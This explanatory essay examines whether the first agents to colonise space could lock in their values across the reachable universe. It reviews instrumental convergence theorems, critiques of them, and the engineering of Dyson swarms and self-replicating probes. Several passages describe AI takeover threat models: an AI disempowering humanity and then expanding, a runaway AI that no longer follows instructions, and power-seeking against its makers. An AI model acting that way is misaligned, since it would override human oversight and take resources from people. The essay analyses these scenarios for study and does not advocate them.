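# Who colonises space first: how much of the cosmos agents with other values could take, and whether it could be undone

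## What is the worry about who colonises space first?

Space colonisation is the founding of self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth, including, eventually, settlements outside the solar system (Gottlieb, 2023, *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*). None exists yet, and the farthest craft humans have launched has covered less than a thousandth of the distance to the nearest star. A small body of theoretical work is about what would happen if an agent began to spread from star to star and from galaxy to galaxy. There is nothing to observe, so this work relies on arguments from physics, economics and ethics.

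The *first wave* is the earliest self-sustaining expansion from a home star to other stars and galaxies. Self-sustaining means that the arrivals can build what they need, including more spacecraft, from the material they find. A probe that only flies past a star does not start a first wave, and neither does a Mars base that depends on supplies from Earth.

The worry is about the goals of whoever colonises space first. If early arrivals keep what they reach, the goals of one group at one moment could determine what happens in a great many galaxies for billions of years, and agents with better goals would find those galaxies already taken.

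### The argument in seven claims

Put as a chain, the argument runs:

1. Some agent is *expansionist*: it keeps acquiring territory and resources wherever it can reach them.
2. That agent can launch. It has the machines and the energy, and nobody stops it.
3. The expansion spreads fast, at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light.
4. It gets to a large share of the *reachable universe*, meaning everything that a probe leaving now could ever arrive at.
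5. It uses up what it takes, or holds it against others.
6. Nobody can reverse this later.
7. Others would have done better with the same resources.

The sections below test these claims one at a time. The conclusion depends on all of them, so their probabilities multiply. Somebody who gave each an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give the whole chain about 21 per cent. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who sounds certain about the conclusion, but a one-in-five chance of losing most of the reachable universe is still too high to ignore.

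Some of the claims matter even if they are only partly true. An expansion that stopped at the edge of the Milky Way would still take about 250 billion stars, by the count used in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Other claims are closer to all-or-nothing, because most of the argument fails if no capable agent wants to expand or if latecomers can easily take territory back.

Agents could hold a galaxy without using its resources. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would sit unobtrusively in other galaxies and do nothing except prevent anyone else from building there, so those galaxies would look untouched.

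The worry depends heavily on the outcome being irreversible, and some of the modelling assumes that it is. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, assumes that claimed resources are safe from seizure, because an owner could destroy them before an invader benefited. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats early space settlement as a possible case of *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

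### How the argument came together

Most of the ideas behind this worry came from people working on other questions. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) sought a better theory of where aliens might be and what they might be doing. Astronomers had tended to rely on intuitions about the character of advanced societies. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for instance, reasoned that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle much of the galaxy. Hanson replaced these intuitions with a selection effect. In his model, colonies differ in their aims, act independently, and keep any empty star they reach first. After enough time, whoever sustains the highest average speed holds the *frontier*, the outer edge of the settled region, whatever the founders cared about. The model also has implications for how much the colonists burn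 along the way.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With ten billion biological humans around an average star, it could hold 10²³ people, and far more if minds can run on computers. For anyone who thinks that more worthwhile lives make a better outcome, the future's value then depends mostly on its size, and Bostrom concluded that making eventual colonisation more likely matters far more than making it sooner. His concern was existential risk, which he defined to include both extinction and anything that permanently and drastically curtails the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. A first wave of colonisers with bad enough goals would count as the second kind of risk even if nobody on Earth died.

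According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used that phrase for the loss from delaying expansion, but writers now mostly use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the newer sense. The worry about the first wave is a worry about flawed expansion, because the galaxies would be settled by agents with the wrong values.

Armstrong and Sandberg added the engineering in a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere but nobody sees any sign of it. They calculated that about six hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. If humans could do this with so little energy, so could any alien civilisation slightly ahead of them, which makes the empty sky harder to explain. The calculation also removes the comforting assumption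 that only a vast and mature civilisation could go first. Later writers often take the result as settled. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) credits the earlier work with showing that such expansion is feasible and focuses on what the probes should do once they arrive. But nobody has built any of the machines, so "feasible" here means compatible with known physics and with some plausible path of invention.

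The idea that the coloniser might be an artificial mind came from people who think about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They reason that more resources help with almost any long-term goal, so such a system might spread across the cosmos whatever its builders intended. Olson describes this argument in *Capturing the cosmos* but doubts it. He thinks that an instruction confining an AI to a small region of space and time should be much easier to get right than an instruction to make everyone happy, so runaway expansion would require people to impose no limits at all. This is a fair reply to the worry that people will be careless, but a weaker one to the worry that they will lose control of the AI, because a well-written instruction does not restrain a system that has stopped following instructions.

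### Who might lead a first wave

If an AI disempowered or killed humanity, Forethought expects that it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. An AI would then be leading the wave of colonisation. But AI would probably travel with any wave, even one led by humans. Armstrong and Sandberg put an AI on board every probe to run the construction work millions of years from home. The machines could be carrying out a human plan or their own, and the two might look much the same from a distance.

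A state, a company or a smaller faction could also lead the first wave of colonisation. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three successive opportunities for a single actor to take control of humanity's long-run path: dominating Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, dominating the sun's energy, and expanding first across the galaxy. The post argues that the contests over Earth and the sun matter most. If so, whoever had already won those contests would usually lead the first wave and extend their existing control outwards.

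Olson expects small, secretive and fanatical groups to colonise space first, using technology they assemble from parts other people developed. He argues that more people will oppose any particular moral programme than support it, so an open project run by a government invites infiltration and sabotage. He reasons from incentives alone, and the scenario depends on the technology becoming cheap enough for a small group to use unnoticed.

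A bad outcome can follow even if no one chooses bad goals. In Hanson's model, the frontier fills with lineages that happened to put speed above everything else, even though their founders may have had quite different hopes. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate only locally, competition shapes them much as it shapes animals, but strong coordination might let them keep the aims they started with.

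Finally, the first colonisers might not come from Earth. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that the bigger the region one considers, the less certain one can be that humans could get there before another civilisation had colonised significant parts of it. If colonisers from Earth did arrive first, they could take galaxies that aliens would otherwise have used.

### Misaligned with what?

An agent is *misaligned* when its goals differ from the goals someone uses to judge the outcome, so the term has meaning only once that standard is specified. Most of the literature takes the standard to be the goals that humanity would endorse with more thought and better information.

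People who agree on all the physical facts about an event can still reach opposite verdicts on it if they judge it by different standards. Prisco (2025), in *The elephant in the space mission control room*, predicts that AI, not biological humans, will fill the universe with "superintelligent consciousness", and welcomes this. Someone who cares specifically about human lives and projects might call the same outcome the greatest loss in history.

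Forethought's essay argues that preferring a universe with a civilisation to an empty one is not enough reason to call an AI takeover bad for the long run, because the takeover would leave a civilisation in place. To call it bad, one has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be *worse* than the human-controlled one. Anyone willing to make that judgement can hardly refuse to compare different human-led futures. The essay says these are likely to vary dramatically in value, so a wave of colonisation led by people can be misaligned too.

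The usual standard is what humanity would endorse on reflection, but no one has yet worked out what that includes, so estimates of how far an agent would fall short of it are uncertain too. One writer's guess, in the post on three stages of competition, is that humanity has something like a 10 to 30 per cent chance of getting through the hard steps needed to work out moral goals for a galactic civilisation, such as understanding consciousness and arriving at a unified theory of morality.

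### Speeds, distances and machines

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, written *c*. Nothing can travel faster than light, so writers on space colonisation give speeds as fractions of *c*. A *light-year* is the distance light travels in a year, and a *parsec*, a unit astronomers use, is 3.26 light-years. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light (0.5*c*) would take about five million years to reach it.

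Energy does not rise in step with speed. The *Lorentz factor*, γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), measures how close a speed v is to the speed of light. It equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as v approaches *c*. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass m is (γ − 1)mc². For one kilogram, ignoring the expansion of space on so short a trip, this gives:

| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy (10¹⁶ joules) | Time to Andromeda (million years) |
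|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 1.15 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.8*c* | 1.67 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.866*c* | 2 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.943*c* | 3 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 0.99*c* | 7.1 | 55 | 2.5 |

Travelling at 0.99*c* instead of 0.5*c* roughly halves the journey time but takes about 39 times the energy. At 0.99*c*, one kilogram has as much kinetic energy as 130 megatons of TNT releases.

Over longer distances the expansion of space matters. *Comoving distance* factors that expansion out. It is usually defined as the distance between two galaxies today, and it stays the same while space stretches between them. Suppose the scale of the universe doubles at regular intervals. A light signal that covers one unit of comoving distance in the first interval covers roughly half a unit in the next, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total never passes two units, however long the signal travels. The real expansion is more complicated,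 but it is accelerating towards this pattern, so the reachable universe has an edge. The matter and energy in the reachable universe, considered as resources for whoever arrives, make up the *cosmic endowment*. This all assumes today's standard cosmology, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* warns that a change in the physics could alter these conclusions dramatically.

A *self-replicating probe*, or von Neumann probe, builds industry and copies of itself from material at its destination. If probes from each settled star settled one more star in every round, the number of settled stars would double each time, and 38 rounds would be enough for all 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part of the probe that does the copying weighs 30 grams, and point out that an acorn of about one gram builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more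 acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a detailed design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

The energy for launching would most likely come from a *Dyson swarm*, a large set of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed such structures in 1960. The sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts about one part in two billion, so even a very incomplete swarm would collect far more power than any civilisation confined to a planet could. In about a billionth of a second, the sun emits enough energy to bring that one-kilogram probe to 0.99*c*. Armstrong and Sandberg would build the collectors from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the sun, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

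## Why would agents with very different goals want distant galaxies?

Expansion is possible because launches need little energy, but that doesn't give anyone a motive to expand. The usual argument for a motive is that, because matter and energy are useful for nearly everything, agents who disagree completely about what to do with a galaxy can still all have a reason to take one.

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve a final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. If the thesis holds for resources in space, we can expect future agents to expand into space even if we know very little about what they will care about.

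### Resources as an all-purpose means

The AI researcher Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy that can do work) and matter, and claimed that having more of them helps with almost any goal. More computers and more power would let the robot play better chess and more games of it, so even this robot would have some use for the matter and energy of a second star.

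Omohundro also gave a reason to expect such single-minded pursuit. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel for nothing. An agent without flaws of this kind behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, its *utility*, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove their own flaws and so approach this ideal. Bostrom is more cautious, and points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all.

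On resources, though, Bostrom goes further than Omohundro. He argues that an agent with mature technology could turn generic matter into whatever it values, including computers, living beings, backup copies of itself and defences. Getting more resources would also become much easier. Once somebody can build a self-replicating probe, one successful launch could open up a large part of the observable universe, so even a small benefit from the extra resources could justify sending it. He concludes that a very wide range of final goals would lead a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals, to send probes in all directions until the expansion of space put the rest of the universe out of reach.

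Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent without the technology may have better uses for its resources than expansion, and a latecomer may find everything taken. If an agent suspects that other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for expanding in ways that he says nobody fully understands.

### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the argument as a small mathematical model. The universe is divided into n regions, each with a state sᵢ. The agent's utility is a sum over regions, U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), and only the final state counts. At each time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and the agent can spend what it gains in one region in any other. It follows the feasible plan with the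 highest final U.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Suppose an agent has the resources to carry out a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, and the new resources would let it get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. They prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's final goal except that it is indifferent to the region and that the new resources would help achieve it. Some critics of Omohundro have said that powerful AI would ignore us, but the theorem shows that indifference alone is not enough to ensure this.

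Even an agent that cares a little about the region will exploit it whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds Δuᵢ, the most that the region's state can alter the agent's utility. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent's actions no effect in a distant region until the agent has acquired and spent the resources needed to get there.

Their illustration, the Bit Universe, represents a region as a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for spent matter. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. Flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The example has two regions, Home and Far, each with ten bits that start at 0. The agent starts with no energy, gets one point for every 1 at Home, and does not care about Far.

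If the agent never leaves Home, it must burn one bit for every bit it flips, so it finishes with five points. If it can reach Far without using energy, it burns all ten bits there and flips all ten at Home, for ten points. If the trip takes two units of energy, the agent burns two Home bits to get there, burns eight bits in Far, and flips the remaining eight at Home, for eight points. A trip that takes f units yields 10 − f points, so the agent does better by going as long as f is below five.

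Suppose instead that the agent likes Far as it is. Far's bits all start at 1, and the agent gets w points for each one that survives. With the fare at two units, staying at Home yields 5 + 10w and going yields 8 + 2w. The agent strips Far if w is below 0.375 and leaves it alone if w is above that. So if w is positive but below 0.375, the agent strips Far even though it would prefer Far intact, other things being equal.

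How far this carries over to real galaxies depends partly on whether the agent still has something to improve. In the example with a fare of two and no concern for Far, the agent leaves two Far bits unburned because it has nothing left to spend the energy on. The model also puts no penalty on waiting, since only the final state counts, so a probe that returns the energy spent on it after three million years is as good as one that returns it the same day. Strictly, a cheap lunch has to give back what it borrowed at every step, so a long flight qualifies only if the whole flight is treated as a single step.

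Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also assumes that moving resources between regions uses none of them up. In reality, no agent could bring much of Andromeda home, but one that wants more of something *anywhere* could use the matter where it finds it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares stress that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on. They think a less perfect agent would also strip the region if it could work out how, but their model cannot show when a particular limited system would start to do so.

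### Which goals reach beyond home

The motive to take distant galaxies is strongest for an agent that values resources in proportion to their amount. Such an agent would risk its home star for any chance better than one in 250 billion of getting the whole Milky Way. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values resources this way, and so does anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible. Some projects would also need vast resources in one coordinated system. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2015) mentions a brain on the scale of a billion light-years. He adds that agents with such plans should hurry, because the accelerating expansion of space keeps carrying matter out of reach.

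A *satiable* goal gains nothing from resources beyond some amount. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps going if it has nothing better to do and gives up nothing that matters by using the resources. This reasoning applies only to an agent that keeps maximising the probability of success. An agent that *satisfices*, accepting any plan that is good enough, can stop. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that building a powerful maximiser to do the job might also count as good enough.

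Security is a more serious reason for a satiable agent to expand than endlessly recounting its paperclips. Suppose it wants 32 paperclips to survive for a billion years. Most disasters are local, so it would help to keep spare copies around other stars and to occupy places from which a rival might attack. Launching probes at every reachable galaxy would take six hours of solar output, only about one part in seven trillion of the sun's remaining five billion years, so a tiny gain in safety could justify using that energy.

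But when expanding takes so few resources, a slight reason against it can also be decisive. One reason Bostrom gives for why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped is fear for its own stability, as when a world government avoids inventions that would help rebels. Colonies thousands of light-years away would be hard to supervise, and if their goals drifted, the agent would have created the rivals it wanted protection from. So a satiable agent may expand for safety or stay at home for safety, depending on how much it trusts its copies. The security argument makes it plausible that satiable agents would expand, but I would not call expansion the default on this evidence.

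Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens in one place, such as its home planet, would harvest the cosmos, both to run computers that work out better uses of its home and to build stronger defences around it. This complicates Olson's suggestion that an instruction confining an AI to a small region should be fairly easy to get right. The instruction has to limit where the AI *acts*, because an AI that only *cares about* a small region can still use everything outside it as resources. This motive weakens with distance. An answer computed in Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to reach home, and signals from the farthest galaxies a probe could reach would never get back, so the main reason left for taking those galaxies is to keep others from having them.

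Impatience is a bigger obstacle to colonising distant galaxies than Bostrom allows. He argues that an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate would never reach a point where further expansion stopped being worthwhile, because discounting shrinks the cost of a later probe as much as its payoff. That is correct, but each probe's payoff still comes later than its cost. Between neighbouring stars the delay might be a decade or two, which an agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent a year could accept. For Andromeda it is at least 2.5 million years. Even if the galaxy were worth a trillion times the cost of the probe, any discount rate above about 0.001 per cent a year would make the launch a loss. An agent with ordinary human impatience might therefore colonise the Milky Way star by star but never send probes to other galaxies.

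An agent whose goal has a short deadline has no reason to expand. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow thinks people who make the standard argument are wrong to assume that an agent would pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. The resources might not be worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he does not try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have little trouble getting resources. Gallow answers that what counts as trouble depends on what an agent wants to avoid, so anyone who says there would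 be little of it is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

To test the thesis, he supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible ways of ranking outcomes, and asks which choices it would probably make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

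The bias towards later choices may be enough to make an agent leave its planet. Suppose that staying at home leads to one possible outcome, launching a probe gives access to 99 others, and the agent's desires rank all 100 at random. In any pair of outcomes, each is equally likely to rank higher, yet there is a 99 per cent chance that the agent's favourite requires a launch. Gallow's result concerns comparisons between two plans at a time. In his replies to commenters, he stands by that result but says he is not at all confident what randomly chosen desires would lead to when an agent can gain power early and use it later. The 99-to-1 example is also weak, because the answer depends on how one counts outcomes and because nobody builds agents with randomly chosen desires.

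Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, focuses on how far agents would go in pursuing power. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that to show AI threatens humanity, one must show that it would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone, and that the theorems do not establish this. They include few assumptions about what designers will do, and they tend to model agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or care about the reasons against it. He thinks the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model ultimately rests on a claim about trade-offs. The Bit Universe partly supports his view, because whether the agent strips Far depends on w, and the theorems give no reason to expect w to be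 low.

Thorstad's objections have less force against expansion into empty space than against a takeover on Earth. The scruples that stop him from robbing banks protect people, and an uninhabited galaxy has no people to protect. An agent with decent scruples could settle Andromeda, and many human enthusiasts for space would approve. But if an AI had to overpower its makers before it could launch anything, his objections would apply in full to that step.

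Philosophers were still disputing the thesis in 2025. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in it but concludes that it may be of limited use for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. That exception could usually apply to space colonisation, because an agent able to build a Dyson swarm and launch probes in every direction may well have no serious rival left in the solar system.

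Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the part of the thesis about preserving goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep the goals it has. If they are right, rationality alone does not ensure that, in a colonisation wave lasting millions of years, the colonists at the frontier will still want what the founder wanted. The wave could still continue under different goals, and a founder who cared about this could try to build copies whose goals stay fixed.

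### Why one expander could be enough

Some astronomers thought that advanced societies would stop growing. Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson quotes, argued in 1984 that the huge distances between stars limit every civilisation's growth. In his view, those that replace material growth with non-material goals survive the resulting crisis, and the galaxy fills with stable and "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Newman and Sagan assumed zero population growth, which makes expansion very slow. They also held that the peaceful disposition of long-lived societies must apply, with very high precision, "to every state and every individual within the civilization".

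That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a hundred groups can launch a wave, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of declining. The chance that all of them decline is about 37 per cent, and with a thousand groups it is about 0.004 per cent. A theory about what advanced societies are *usually* like therefore does little to rule out expansion, because the few exceptions are the ones that spread. Competition among the colonists could later favour the fastest, but the argument does not depend on that.

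Olson builds this idea into his cosmological model. He calls an expansion aggressive if its frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of the individual spacecraft, instead of creeping outwards under population pressure. He grants that most advanced civilisations may turn inward, but these would occupy an insignificant share of the universe and would not get in the way, so the few aggressive expanders would end up controlling essentially all the resources. In his scenario, starting such an expansion takes only one self-replicating probe with sufficiently detailed instructions. It could also happen unintentionally, since Olson includes the case of a runaway AI that people switched on without enough safeguards.

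Critics in the 1980s objected that nobody would release self-replicating probes, because the probes would keep copying themselves until they had consumed everything, defeating their makers' purposes. Olson replies that this objection applies only to badly instructed probes. However, his claim about who ends up with the resources is an assumption of the model, and it presupposes that the non-expanders do nothing. They might object to losing every galaxy they had chosen not to settle. To prevent this far from home, they would need something like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, and so would have to spread across the universe themselves.

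We cannot tell from the empty sky how common the motive to expand is. Olson notes that his model fits what astronomers see only if aggressive expansion is rare, but it could be rare because technological life hardly ever arises or because most of it prefers to stay at home. We also cannot infer from this argument whether a lone expanding agent would be benevolent or have other values.

Whether anyone launches probes depends mostly on how many groups can decide independently. At least one launch is very likely if a thousand rival groups can each build probes with few resources, even if nearly all of them are content to stay. But if a single authority controls the sun's energy and everyone's access to it, that authority alone decides, whatever most other agents want.

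## How soon could a wave start, and how fast could it travel?

A first wave needs an energy source far bigger than anything on Earth, so the earliest launch date depends on how long it takes to build one. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a plan from the first mine to the last launch. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task without human help. The first assumption allows for self-replicating machines, since living things copy themselves, and artificial minds, since brains exist. They think both could plausibly be available within the next few millennia. Most of the rest of the plan is arithmetic about energy and mass.

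### Taking Mercury apart

Dismantling Mercury means lifting all of its material out of its own gravity, which takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The sun emits that much energy in about 79 minutes, but the project couldn't capture the sun's whole output at first, so Armstrong and Sandberg assume it starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that mine rock and throw it into space. Other machines turn the rock into orbiting collectors, which beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

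They assume that a third of the sunlight hitting each collector reaches Mercury as useful power, and that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material. They also assume that half of the material can be made into collectors, and that turning a load of rock into working collectors takes five years. Lifting a kilogram off the surface takes about nine megajoules. On these figures, the first square kilometre of panels would lift enough rock in five years for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors, and each of those square kilometres would then do the same. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

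Because the growth compounds, making the first array a hundred times smaller would add only four or five years. The processing time matters much more. Cutting it from five years to one would reduce the calculated total to about a decade. The big technological assumption is full automation. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great expense, but nobody knows how to build one that runs and expands without people.

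Their timetable also leaves out heat. A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that if the sun's full output became heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to radiate it away. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K. A cooler surface radiates less heat, so the miners would have to use less power and work more slowly. If half the energy goes into lifting and half becomes heat, dismantling the planet takes about 50 years at 4,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 K. If only a tenth goes into lifting, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, it takes nine times as long at each temperature.

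So 31 years is almost certainly too short to dismantle all of Mercury, but a first wave doesn't need all of it. Launches that would take six hours with a complete swarm would take about 250 days with a thousandth of one. Even at Armstrong and Sandberg's low efficiency, lifting a thousandth of Mercury would take about 13 years with the surface at 2,000 K, or 200 years at 1,000 K. Thinner collectors would shorten this. Armstrong and Sandberg assume iron half a millimetre thick, but think a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts, is more likely. The builders could also mine asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they are small and far apart. The main asteroid belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass, but still several thousandths.

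A swarm also needs upkeep. Project Dyson's *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Brian Lacki that collisions between satellites would grind an uncontrolled swarm at Earth's distance from the sun to dust in 41,000 years. That is plenty of time for a launch lasting hours or months, so upkeep matters more to anyone who wants to keep using the swarm afterwards.

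### How fast could the industry grow?

Recent work on self-replicating industry suggests that five years per cycle may be too slow an estimate. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumed that AI and robots did all the work and that industry reinvested everything it made. Production would then double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction delays. This would require no new technology beyond the AI and the robots.

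In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (2026), Binder no longer limited himself to existing methods and designed a solar power system to reproduce quickly. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and only have to last a year. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After adding the factories and supply-chain delays, he found that the power supply could double in ten days to a month.

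Humanity uses about 18 terawatts, and the sun emits roughly 2 × 10¹³ times as much, which is about 44 doublings. Industry would match the sun's output in 44 years if it doubled every year, or in less than four years if it doubled every month. However, Binder's design is for Earth, where covering all the land with his panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today. The other 36 would have to happen in space, with different materials and machines, and his calculations don't cover how long they would take. He also thinks that, even on Earth, robots and computer chips might be harder to multiply quickly than power stations because they have longer supply chains.

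In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. I think that's right, and even more so for a Dyson swarm.

Construction can only begin after somebody has invented the machines, and hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long that would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises this gap. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted a timescale of a few millennia. Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific machine, stating assumptions about AI, and estimating the development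 time from there. It cites some encouraging precedents, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's argument in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, but admits that it picked examples that worked out.

The larger uncertainty about the starting date is therefore when the machines will be invented. Once they work, building a usable fraction of a swarm might take anywhere from a few years to a few centuries.

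### Launching and stopping

A one-kilogram probe travelling at 0.5*c* has 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy. Humanity currently uses that much energy in 13 minutes, and the sun emits it in 37 trillionths of a second. At 0.99*c* the probe has 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, which humanity uses in eight and a half hours and the sun emits in 1.4 billionths of a second.

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch probes with a launcher that stays at home rather than with rockets, because a rocket spends most of its energy pushing its own fuel. They assume that half the energy supplied to the launcher ends up in the probe. One candidate is a coilgun, which accelerates an object along a barrel with magnetic coils. Physics allows this, but a coilgun that accelerated probes at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 560 million kilometres long to reach 0.99*c*, nearly four times the distance from Earth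 to the sun. Pushing the probe with lasers or particle beams would avoid the need for a barrel.

Stopping is harder, because nobody is waiting at the other end with a launcher in reverse. The probe has to carry its own brakes. For a rocket with exhaust speed *u*, the relativistic rocket equation gives

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)],

where m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ the mass that comes to rest. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is close to v/c at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches *c*. Since it sits in an exponent, a slow exhaust is ruinous. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate *u* at about 0.04*c* for nuclear fission, 0.08*c* for fusion and 0.57*c* for antimatter. A fission rocket that stops 30 grams from 0.5*c* starts with a mass of about 31 tons. To stop the same 30 grams from 0.99*c*, it would have to start out heavier than Jupiter.

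They therefore match each kind of rocket to a speed it can handle. Their launch times assume a full swarm with all its power going into the launches:

| Braking rocket | Speed | Mass with 30 g payload | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500-ton payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tons | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tons | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
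| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 0.99*c* | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in their title are for fusion, which takes the longest of the four launches. It takes longer than fission partly because its faster probes can reach more target galaxies. The probe without a braking rocket relies on the expansion of space to gradually reduce its speed relative to the galaxies around it, which works only for distant targets. A magnetic sail, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, might work for nearer ones, but they leave it out to keep the design conservative.

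Armstrong and Sandberg are less conservative about the fission rocket, which they assume uses 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available from its uranium. At 50 per cent, the 31 tons would become about 3,400. They admit that this assumption may be the weakest part of their claim to conservatism.

Payload affects the timetable even more. The 500-ton replicator is almost 17 million times heavier than the 30-gram one, so launching it takes millennia instead of hours. After arriving, Freitas's 500-ton design would also take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it has to gather fuel. The argument for 30 grams comes from biology. A plant seed can weigh as little as a millionth of a gram, and a bacterium weighs far less. The replicator's memory could also be light, since three grams at the density of DNA could have held all the data in the human world when Armstrong and Sandberg wrote.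 A theoretical design exists for a molecular assembler lighter than a bacterium, but there is no known way to build one, and their plan doesn't depend on it.

### What limits a probe's speed?

Sandberg looked for the limits that would remain for a civilisation with perfect machines. Suppose it turns a share *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Each kilogram of probe then gets (1 − *f*)/*f* kilograms' worth of energy. Setting this equal to γ − 1, the kinetic energy per unit of mass-energy, gives γ = 1/*f* and

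v = c√(1 − f²).

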